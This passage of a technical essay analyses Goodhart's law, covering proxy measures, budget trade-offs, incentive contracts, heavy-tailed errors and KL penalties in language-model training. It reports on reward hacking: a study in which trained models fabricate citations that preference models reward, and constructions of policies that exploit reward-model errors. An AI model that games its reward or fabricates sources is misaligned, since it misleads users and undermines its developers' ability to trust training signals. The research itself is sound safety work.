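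*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two kinds of explanation. In its account, basic limits and flawed data set a minimum rate of hallucination, and right-or-wrong tests and reward models raise the rate above that minimum. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. It is also close to what Kalai and colleagues claim, since their account begins with errors from pretraining.

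The scores that matter most may come from the human preferences developers use to train models, rather than from benchmarks. People may reward an answer for looking well supported without checking it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea on 900 questions, using models from before and after the later stages of training. The share of fabricated citations was 4.8% before those stages and 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the fully trained models, but not in the base models. A simple preference model that used only surface features of citations favored the fully trained models' answers 86% of the time, largely because those answers contained more citations.

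However, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply citations they didn't have. Naboulsi concludes that reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

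## Targets with several components and a limited budget

If a proxy equals the target plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, optimizing the proxy harder still raises the target on average, as in the earlier case of normal noise. This result may not hold if the noise has rare, enormous values. In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth treats the result as a puzzle, because Goodhart's law seems to appear everywhere, yet the simplest model of an imperfect measure doesn't produce it.

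Wentworth's answer starts from an old story in which officials judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Buying another machine changes only the number, so the count is a good guide to buying machines. Changing the mould affects both number and size, so a manager can raise the count by making smaller nails. A proxy is safe if the manager's actions affect the target only through it, but it can fail if an action also affects the target in some other way.

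Even then, harm isn't certain. A factory with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to make nails that are too big as too small, and shrinking giant nails improves both their number and their usefulness. Wentworth therefore assumes that the starting point is a Pareto optimum, where nobody can improve one quantity without giving up some of another. This is plausible because nobody objects to improvements that require no sacrifice, so people usually make them quickly. From such a point, raising the count always means giving up some usefulness. That may still help at first if the factory has favoured quality too heavily over quantity, but continued pressure to raise the count eventually goes past the best balance.

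### One budget, four targets

Suppose a school has 100 hours of lessons to divide between arithmetic (x) and reasoning (y). The test covers only arithmetic, so the proxy is x. The school currently spends 20 hours on arithmetic and 80 on reasoning, and pressure to raise the proxy leads it to move hours from reasoning to arithmetic. The effect on the target depends on how the target combines x and y.

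| Target | 20 and 80 (start) | 50 and 50 | 80 and 20 | 99 and 1 | 100 and 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + y | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| √x + √y | 13.4 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 10 |
| The smaller of x and y | 20 | 50 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| log x + log y | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | Falls without limit |

If the target is the sum, an hour of one subject fully replaces an hour of the other, and ignoring reasoning does no harm. If the target is the sum of the square roots, each extra hour of a subject adds less than the one before. Moving hours into arithmetic then helps until the split is equal and hurts after that, and the target falls below its starting value once arithmetic passes 80 hours. If the target is the smaller of the two, as when each skill is useless without the other, it rises more at first and then falls to zero. The logarithm suits things people cannot do without,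 such as food and water.

All four targets can look equally safe in ordinary data. Suppose inspectors compare schools that have between 50 and 150 lesson hours and that all spend a fifth of those hours on arithmetic. Schools that spend more hours on arithmetic then also spend more on reasoning, so the correlation between x and the target is at least 0.99 in all four cases. The correlation arises because schools differ in total hours, but pressure on a single school changes how it divides its hours.

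Unused resources can be just as misleading. If the school starts with 20 hours of arithmetic, 60 of reasoning and 20 wasted, it can use the wasted hours to double arithmetic without cutting reasoning. The square-root target rises from 12.2 to 14.1, and the proxy appears to work. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argues that a proxy looks good in the first place only because people have seen it rise before the limit on resources was reached.

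### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about a robot that optimises an incomplete proxy on a person's behalf. The state of the world, s, is a list of attributes that the person cares about. They assume that:

- The target G(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
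- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with each attribute it covers, and leaves out at least one.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower the attribute a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy covers, and raise the proxy. Minimizing the omitted attributes isn't necessarily harmful. For example, it does no harm when the target is x + y.

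The main theorem's extra condition for harm is that, ignoring the floors, the set of states within the budget where the target is at least u is compact for every level u. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually drives the target to u or below, however low u is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, there is no such guarantee.

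Compactness here means that the set includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity, so going too far in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than u. The proof relies mainly on this assumption. Compactness ensures that, among the affordable states with a target of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can give up some of an omitted attribute to raise the proxy further, provided the floor is low enough to allow it. No affordable state with a target of at least u has a proxy that high, so a robot that maximises the proxy must end up below u.

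The sum x + y fails the test. If hours could be negative, the school could give up any amount of y and make up for it with x, so the set would be unbounded. The logarithmic target passes if the attributes are log x and log y, which have no lower bound. The square-root target stops falling at 10 because the school can't spend less than zero hours on reasoning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive compactness from diminishing returns. They define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal contribution to the target divided by its marginal cost. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both target and cost, and every attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive number.

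The curvature can be in the budget constraint instead of the target. In one of their examples, a company recommends content and cares about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. As the company raises revenue and engagement equally, the other two fall, and the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5. If no value can go below zero, further optimisation lowers the total to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

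### The proposed remedies

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything that the proxy omits. If the proxy also matches how the person values the attributes it covers, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the target. However, this would rule out any improvement at the school, which can't add arithmetic without cutting reasoning. The remedy works better when there are spare resources or when the proxy covers several attributes that the robot can trade against each other.

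A second remedy is for the person to update the proxy as the world changes. This doesn't help in the worst case, because a robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. If the proxy then covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, raising it is sure to improve the target up to a point. With the square-root target, an hour of arithmetic is initially worth twice as much as an hour of reasoning, so the school is right to increase arithmetic until it reaches 50 hours, when an hour of either is worth the same. The robot must also work slowly enough for the person to notice and react.

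The two remedies work best together. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. If the target has diminishing returns and the cost function is convex, this leads to the best state the budget allows.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much each one matters. A person who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests the weaker rule of stopping when things get worse, but even this requires knowing whether the target is improving or declining, and the damage may appear late or have a cause other than optimizing the proxy.

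### A simpler condition for harm

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition, too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose the target is x + y, neither quantity can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, so compactness holds. Maximising x alone drives y to zero and brings the target to about 4.25. That is a loss if x and y both started at 3, where the target was 6, but a gain if both started at 2, where it was 4. Compactness therefore doesn't guarantee harm at the actual floor, which here is zero.

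The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any target with a limit on how bad things can get. In Neth's example, rescaling the target to run from 0 to 1 violates the condition without changing how the target ranks states, and optimizing the proxy still leads to the same bad corner.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and that every state within the budget with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Since full optimisation drives omitted attributes to their floors, the target must then end up lower than it began. The school meets this condition with the square-root target, because its target is already 13.4 and could reach at most 10 with no hours spent on reasoning. A school that spent 20 hours on each subject and wasted the other 60 would not meet it. Putting all 100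 hours into arithmetic would raise that school's target from 8.9 to 10, still well short of the possible 14.1.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, but it is useful because it leads people to ask whether losing the neglected component entirely would be worse than the current situation, whatever they gained in return. They can often answer this without knowing the whole functional form. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, however, the condition concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Both also assume that the optimiser has enough control to drive an omitted attribute to its floor.

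The same comparison shows how much better measurement is worth. With the square-root target, maximising the arithmetic test score leaves the school 4.1 below the best split, so measuring and maximising the true target would be worthwhile if doing so lowered the target by less than 4.1.

### Counting everything but combining it badly

Neth separates a proxy that leaves components out from one that includes them all but combines them too simply, and the theorems apply directly only to omissions. The school example shows that the other mistake can be just as costly. Suppose the school tests both subjects and adds the scores, with arithmetic counting 1% more:

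M = 1.01x + y

An hour of arithmetic always raises M more than an hour of reasoning, so the school maximises M by spending all 100 hours on arithmetic. The square-root target falls to 10, as it did when nobody tested reasoning. More tests would correct the structural error of leaving out reasoning, but not the functional error of adding the scores.

If the proxy has the right functional form, even badly wrong weights do little damage. Suppose the true target is 2√x + √y and the school maximises √x + √y. It divides the hours equally and scores 21.2 on the true target, compared with a best possible score of 22.4.

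A small mistake in weighting can also cause a large loss when the limited resource is time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a system that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, but the system then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the reward for the goal is 1,000 and each attempt takes 1,000 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives a reward of 50 for each step in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the system maximizes the proxy by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

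### What economists look for in a measure

Economists have studied the same problem as a question about pay. The economist George Baker argued in 1992, and again in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), that a good performance measure is one that responds to people's actions in the same proportions as the employer's objective does. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a version with two tasks. Let a₁ and a₂ be a teacher's effort on arithmetic and reasoning:

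G = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + noise

M = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

The school pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of M, and effort costs the teacher ½a₁² + ½a₂². One more unit of effort on arithmetic earns bg₁ and costs a₁, so the teacher chooses a₁ = bg₁ and, by the same reasoning, a₂ = bg₂. The average target minus the cost of effort is then

b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²)

which is highest when

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) · cos θ

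Here |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths only corrects for the units of the measure. The angle determines how useful the measure is, because the best bonus gives a net gain of ½|f|² cos² θ, which is a fraction cos² θ of the highest possible gain, ½|f|². The table assumes that both tasks contribute equally to the target.

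| Effects on the measure (g₁, g₂) | Angle | Best bonus | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 0° | 1 | 100% |
| 3, 1 | 27° | 0.4 | 80% |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| 1, −1 | 90° | 0 | 0% |

A bonus more than twice the best size leaves the school and teacher together worse off than no bonus, because the cost of effort grows faster than its benefits.

Correlation between M and G does not reliably indicate the angle. Gibbons, drawing on Baker, compares a division's earnings with its company's share price. The same business cycles move both, so the two measures may be highly correlated, but earnings reflect only short-term actions. If one action affected only earnings and another affected only the share price, the angle would be 90° and a bonus based on earnings would be useless, however high the correlation.

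The measure with the smallest angle to the target isn't always the best one. In *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, Schnedler (2006) considers risk-averse agents and measures that are equally responsive to effort relative to their noise. A perfectly aligned measure is then sure to be best only if all tasks are equally difficult and effort on one doesn't make another harder or easier. If one task is harder than another, Schnedler's formulas imply that the best measure underweights the harder task relative to its value to the employer.

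Employers can reduce the angle by adding measures. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, suggest this as one reason for a "balanced scorecard", which combines financial and non-financial measures. Removing the bonus is only a partial solution. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that a teacher may still teach to the test because good scores could lead to a future pay rise or a better class.

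### When tasks compete for attention

In the model with two tasks, a bonus for arithmetic never reduces reasoning, because the cost of each task is separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, allow the tasks to compete. If the measure covers only arithmetic and risk is not a concern, the best bonus is

value of one more unit of arithmetic − (reasoning given up for it × value of a unit of reasoning)

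as long as the teacher still does some of both. Suppose a unit of each is worth 1. If the teacher gives up half a unit of reasoning for each extra unit of arithmetic, the best bonus is 0.5. If teaching arithmetic makes reasoning easier to teach, so that reasoning rises by half a unit instead, the best bonus is 1.5.

In the extreme case, the teacher finds an hour of work on either subject equally burdensome. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Suppose that amount is 100 hours. With no bonus, the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow the school's wishes. With even a tiny bonus for arithmetic, the teacher does best by spending no time on reasoning. If the target is the smaller of x and y, it falls from 50 under an even split to 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed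 wage is the best linear pay scheme, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why performance pay is rarer than simpler theories predict. For example, commercial building contracts often reward finishing on time, but home renovation contracts seldom do, even though delays are common and disruptive. They suggest the reason is that commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. They acknowledge that it could also be that homeowners often change the design midway, which would invalidate the deadline.

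Employers can also separate the tasks. One teacher could teach arithmetic with a bonus and another could teach reasoning for a fixed wage, so that neither has a reason to neglect one subject for the other. Or they can choose someone whose preferences offset the gap in the measure. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that when a company can measure profit better than its social impact, a manager biased towards impact may be the best choice. The company can then reward profit strongly without distorting how the manager divides resources.

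### Why should the mismatch hurt?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, has asked why a mismatch between proxy and target should be harmful when it could just as well be helpful. For any target G, define a mirror-image target:

G′ = 2M − G

G′ is close to M wherever G is. In the earlier example, G = M − 0.01M³, so its mirror image is G′ = M + 0.01M³. At M = 10, G has fallen to 0 and G′ has risen to 20. Ordinary data would support either target, so we need a reason to expect the harmful one. Armstrong calls the helpful case the reverse Goodhart problem.

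Maximising M is rarely the best way to raise G′, so a person whose target has doubled has still missed a better result. That is different from a collapse in the target, which leaves the person worse off than if they had done nothing. The reply that any deviation from the target counts as a failure, whatever its direction, overlooks this difference.

Another reply is that overshooting wastes effort, as when a student who needs only a B works hard enough to get an A. This is a real loss, but it comes from the extra effort itself and would exist even if the proxy were perfect.

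Others argue that we have no reason to expect a correlation to hold far outside ordinary conditions, so the target should drift back to its average. This explains why a proxy might stop working, but it predicts harm only if the starting point was better than average. It may often be, because people have usually improved things already, as Wentworth assumes.

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong himself responds that someone who expects harm must already know something about the target. The proxy M is the target G plus an error ξ, so the target falls only if the error rises by more than the proxy does. If a given error meets this condition, the same error with its sign reversed does not. Someone who considers the two signs equally likely should therefore think harm is less likely than not.

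The limited budget provides some of that missing knowledge. Suppose a school's target is the proxy plus some value for reasoning. The mirror-image target, the proxy minus that value, would belong to a school that considers reasoning undesirable. Most people know they want more of the things their proxies omit, such as health, safety or friendship. If those things need the same resources as the proxy, optimizing the proxy will take resources away from them.

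When the omitted component is unwanted, the proxy can understate the gain in the target. Suppose the 80 hours go to paperwork and the target is x − 0.1y. Raising x from 20 to 100 then raises the target from 12 to 100, a gain of 88 compared with 80 for the proxy. A limited budget therefore makes the proxy overstate the gain only when the omitted component is a good. Even then, the loss outweighs the gain only if the target has diminishing returns or the budget constraint is curved.

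Armstrong also gives a more natural source of helpful mismatches: a proxy that is more cautious than the target. One example is a person who wants the highest total welfare but works to help whoever is worst off. Similarly, if the school's target was √x + √y but it maximised the smaller of x and y, it would divide the hours equally and get the best possible result.

### Linear values and diminishing returns

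Stuart Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) that putting everything into one option can be the right choice when values are linear, even though it looks like a typical Goodhart failure. In his example, a robot can stand in a left, middle or right square. Its designers want it to spend time either on the left or on the right, and the robot considers the left slightly more likely, so it goes left and stays there forever. If the designers did not know in advance which side would seem more likely, they would have approved this policy whichever side they wanted, because moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle.

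The school would face the same choice if it thought there was a 60% chance that only arithmetic matters and a 40% chance that only reasoning does. If each hour spent on the subject that matters is worth 1, the school gets the highest expected value, 60, by spending all 100 hours on arithmetic. If the value is instead the square root of the hours spent on that subject, the best split is about 69 hours of arithmetic and 31 of reasoning, with an expected value of 7.2. Spending every hour on arithmetic would give only 6.

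Diminishing returns also make the decision less sensitive to small errors. If the chance that arithmetic is what matters falls from 51% to 49%, the linear school moves all 100 hours to reasoning, while the square-root school moves four.

Armstrong concludes that people fear extreme outcomes partly because they know their values have diminishing returns, while the models they work with are linear. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. But putting diminishing returns into the objective helps only if the objective includes the component that would otherwise be neglected. If a school is certain that reasoning doesn't matter, it will spend all 100 hours on arithmetic, whether its objective counts hours or their square roots. *When Goodharting is optimal* treats this kind of omission as probably the most important problem to solve, because simple proxies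 often leave the true target out of the possibilities considered.

The rate at which returns diminish also matters, and a commenter on the post points out that it may be hard to learn. If a system averages over several possible rates, the slowest ones produce the largest numbers and can dominate the result. Armstrong proposes rescaling the numbers so that no rate dominates merely because its numbers are larger, though he acknowledges that every standard method of rescaling introduces small distortions.

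## When extreme proxy values are mostly error

A proxy can fail under optimization pressure even if it omits nothing and its error is independent of the target. In the model M = G + ξ, the proxy M is the target G plus an error ξ. When M is very high, G may be very high, ξ may be very high, or both may be fairly high. Which is most likely depends on how quickly extreme values of G and ξ become rare.

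Suppose the proxy is the sum of the target G and an error ξ, which are independent and follow the same distribution. If both are standard normal, a total of 8 is about 9 million times as likely to come from 4 and 4 as from 8 and 0. If both are exponential, every split of a given total is equally likely. If both follow a power law with probability 1/x³ of exceeding x, a total of 20 is about 770 times as likely to come from 19 and 1 as from 10 and 10.

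When a proxy is the sum of its target and an error, and their tails differ, an extreme proxy value usually comes from the one with the heavier tail. Suppose the target is standard normal and the error follows a power law that puts it above 10 once in 1,000 cases. The target exceeds 10 only about once in 10²³ cases, so almost every proxy value far above 10 is due to a large error.

The same arithmetic can make extreme proxy values mostly reflect the target. If the target exceeds x with probability 1/x² and the error with probability 1/x³, a target above 100 is 100 times as common as an error above 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both follow power laws and the error has the lighter tail, the correlation between proxy and target among the selected cases tends to 1 as selection gets stricter.

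### How much a high proxy value reveals

A case whose target is one point higher can clear a threshold t with an error one point smaller. The effect of selection depends on how much more common the smaller error is. The table shows the probability that an error exceeds t − 1 divided by the probability that it exceeds t, for the three distributions in the earlier table of tails.

| Threshold t | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
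| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, cases with higher target values have a growing advantage in clearing the threshold as it rises, so stricter selection keeps raising the average target value. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same, and at some point stricter selection stops helping. With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks towards zero, so cases that clear a very high threshold have hardly higher target values, on average, than cases picked at random.

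Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two opposite results for errors independent of the target as the selection threshold t rises. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and heavier than the target's by a factor that grows somewhat faster than t, the average target above the threshold returns to what it would be without selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it is no worse than not selecting. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target rises without limit.

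*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) finds that, when the target has a maximum, the effect of increasing selection depends on the distribution of the errors. The average target approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, approaches a plateau between the mean and the maximum if they have exponential tails, and returns to the mean if they are heavy-tailed. The paper also proves that more selection never lowers the average target if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for the normal and exponential distributions.

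To see how soon the three outcomes diverge, suppose pupils' learning is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the test error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between score and learning is then 0.94, whatever the error's distribution. The table gives the average learning of the pupils a school would select.

| Share selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
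| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top 1 in 1 million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

A school that took the top 10% could not tell from its results which kind of error it had. At the top 1 in 10,000, the power-law error removes about three quarters of the gain. But if the error is independent of the target, the selected pupils never average below the original 0.5, because a higher target value never reduces a pupil's chance of clearing the threshold.

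El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why the correlation among the selected pupils can still turn negative. With the 1/x³ power law, errors that exceed x average 1.5x. If the threshold is 2, a pupil who has learned nothing needs an error of at least 2. Such errors average 3, so the average score is also 3. A pupil with learning of 1 needs an error of at least 1, and those average 1.5, for an average score of 2.5. So among pupils who clear the threshold, those who have learned least tend to have the highest scores.

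### A rule of thumb for selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb, which is not to select a smaller share of cases than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

The smallest top fraction that a proxy supports selecting is the standard deviation of its error divided by that of the target. A correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target then supports selecting only about the top half, and 0.99 supports selecting the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

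The rule is for a target with a maximum and an error that follows a power law. It would be needlessly strict for normal errors, and it doesn't fit a target that itself follows a power law. In one example with such a target, the error had a heavier tail than the target but was only 1/256 as large, and the decline didn't begin until around the top 1 in 4 million. The rule can be very cautious even in the case it was meant for. In the power-law column above, the school would stop at the top 35% under the rule, but average learning keeps rising until about the top 9%.

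El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of log-normal error, whose tail is heavy but lighter than any power law's. Their numerical results suggested that the target rises, falls and then rises again, though they warn that the computations may be unreliable. Any second rise must be temporary, because the theorem of Gui and colleagues covers log-normal errors and shows that the target returns to its mean.

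### Dropping the assumption of independence

If the target and the error are jointly normal, dependence between them changes only how fast selection helps. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for high thresholds m, the average target of the selected cases is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

In the earlier school example, with standard deviations of 20 for learning and 10 for the error, the multiplier is 0.8 when c is zero. It falls to 0.71 if c is 100 and rises to 1 if c is −100. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between proxy and target, so the multiplier is positive whenever the two are positively correlated. In the normal case, the expected target then keeps rising with the proxy, however high the proxy gets.

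The correlation within the selected group still weakens, as in the benign outcome described earlier. With c at zero, it drops from 0.89 among all pupils to 0.53 among the top 1% by score and 0.42 among the top 1 in 10,000. Yet average learning rises from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top 1 in 10,000. The correlation weakens because pupils at the very top have almost the same score, and the small differences between their scores are mostly luck.

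Normally distributed errors make extreme proxy values misleading when the errors have a larger spread for cases with a low target value. Suppose a weak pupil's learning is 0 and their score has an error with a standard deviation of 2, while a strong pupil's learning is 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1. The strong pupil has a 50% chance of scoring above 1, compared with 31% for the weak pupil. Both have a 16% chance of scoring above 2, but the weak pupil is 17 times as likely to score above 4.

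Gui and colleagues prove that in such cases the strictest selection ends up at whatever target level has the widest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than a random draw. They simulated six settings in which low targets had the widest errors, with n up to 512. In four of them, the target clearly rose and then fell as n increased. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked pairs of cases correctly 83% of the time.

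Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Taking the better of two answers beats taking one whenever a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. For large n, the average scores no longer matter much. If scores are normal and wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy eventually falls to zero, even if correct answers score higher on average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

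n = exp( (gap between the average scores)² / (2 × (difference in spread)²) )

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the formula gives an n of about 7. At 1.3 it gives 260, and at 1.2 it gives 270,000. Yano and colleagues say the formula gives only the rough scale of the best n. Even so, the result depends heavily on a difference in spread that ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal.

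Reducing errors can even make strict selection worse. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal target and a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the error is independent of the target, stricter selection on the proxy raises the average target without limit. If the error instead disappears whenever the target is below −1 or above 1, the proxy is more accurate, but errors no longer raise the proxy values of the best cases. The highest proxy values then come from cases with targets between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, so under extreme selection the average target ends up no higher than 1.

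### A correlation of 0.997 that leads to collapse

In the heavy-tailed example of Majka and El-Mhamdi, the target falls all the way to its minimum. The earlier formula ξ = √(1 + E/G) is one version of this example, and the general version is

ξ = η · (1 + E/G)^(1/(b − 1))

G and E are independent and exponential with mean 1, and η is the smallest possible error. The error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b − 1), so a smaller b gives a heavier tail. With η = 0.1 and b = 4, the error has a standard deviation of 0.087, compared with 1 for the target, and the correlation between proxy and target is about 0.997.

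A case's proxy value can exceed a high threshold m in two ways. The target can be large and the error small, with probability about e^(0.1 − m), or the target can be close to zero and the error large, with probability about (0.1/m)³. The first probability is much larger at moderate thresholds, but it shrinks much faster as m increases.

| Threshold m | Cases above it | Share of them with a huge error | Average target |
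| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 in 130 | 0.1% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,500 | 2% | 10.7 |
| 12 | 1 in 135,000 | 8% | 11.9 |
| 15 | 1 in 1.6 million | 47% | 8.5 |
| 18 | 1 in 5.3 million | 91% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1 in 7.9 million | 98% | 0.37 |

The average target value peaks at a threshold of a little over 12. By a threshold of 20, it has fallen well below 1, which is the average for a case picked at random. Selection works almost perfectly up to a threshold of 10, and a sample of 10,000 cases would probably not reveal the later decline.

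Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the target falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, even though huge errors are then rarer. For very high thresholds, the average target is about (η/m)^(b − 1), which shrinks faster when b is larger. This happens because the size of the error depends on the target. If b is 4, an error of 20, which is 200 times η, requires E/G to be about 200³, or 8 million. E is rarely large, so G must be tiny. If b is 3, which gives a heavier tail, E/G only has to be about 40,000, so G can be 200 times as large.

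But those errors are rarer, so the collapse starts at a higher threshold. At a threshold of 15, the average target is 0.12 with b = 3, 8.5 with b = 4 and 15.9 with b = 6. The lighter tail is still safer for anyone choosing from a pool of realistic size.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep a language model close to its original version, where the reward model's scores are accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in those scores make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

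Their construction leaves almost all of the model's output unchanged and moves a small share, c/t, to outputs with a reward above some very high level t. The average reward rises by about c or more, because c/t × t = c. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(M > t) )

If the reward has a light tail, the logarithm grows at least in proportion to t and cancels the shrinking factor in front. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly, so the divergence tends to zero. The table shows this for c = 10 and a reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

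| Level t | Share moved above it | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 15 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

The same gain of 15 would take a KL divergence of at least 12 nats if the reward were exponential and 112 nats if it were normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

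The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty on divergence, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still improve the target. They worry more about a cap on divergence. Under a cap, a system that makes its rare exploits more extreme must reduce divergence elsewhere, and it loses less reward by making its ordinary answers worse than by exploiting less often. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the target, they prove that relaxing the penalty raises the target without limit.

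In the last column of the table, the chi-squared divergence grows by a factor of 100 at each step while the KL divergence shrinks, which suggests using chi-squared as the penalty instead. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend it for other reasons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that penalize large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward, for a class of heavy tails that are lighter than power laws.

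They also show that best-of-n avoids the worst of the problem. It can't make any output more than n times as likely, whereas the example in the first row of the table makes some outputs 10 million times as likely.

### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, give heavy-tailed scores. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores of the chat responses looked roughly normal, as did Pythia's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

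Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary response, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02. The theorem describes enormous gains from very little divergence.

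These tests measured the whole score rather than the error alone, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also don't explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the target fall, since independent light-tailed errors cannot cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on the target, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

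Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially. They raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the original signs, and trained a small language model on the transformed scores. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for the target, rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off.

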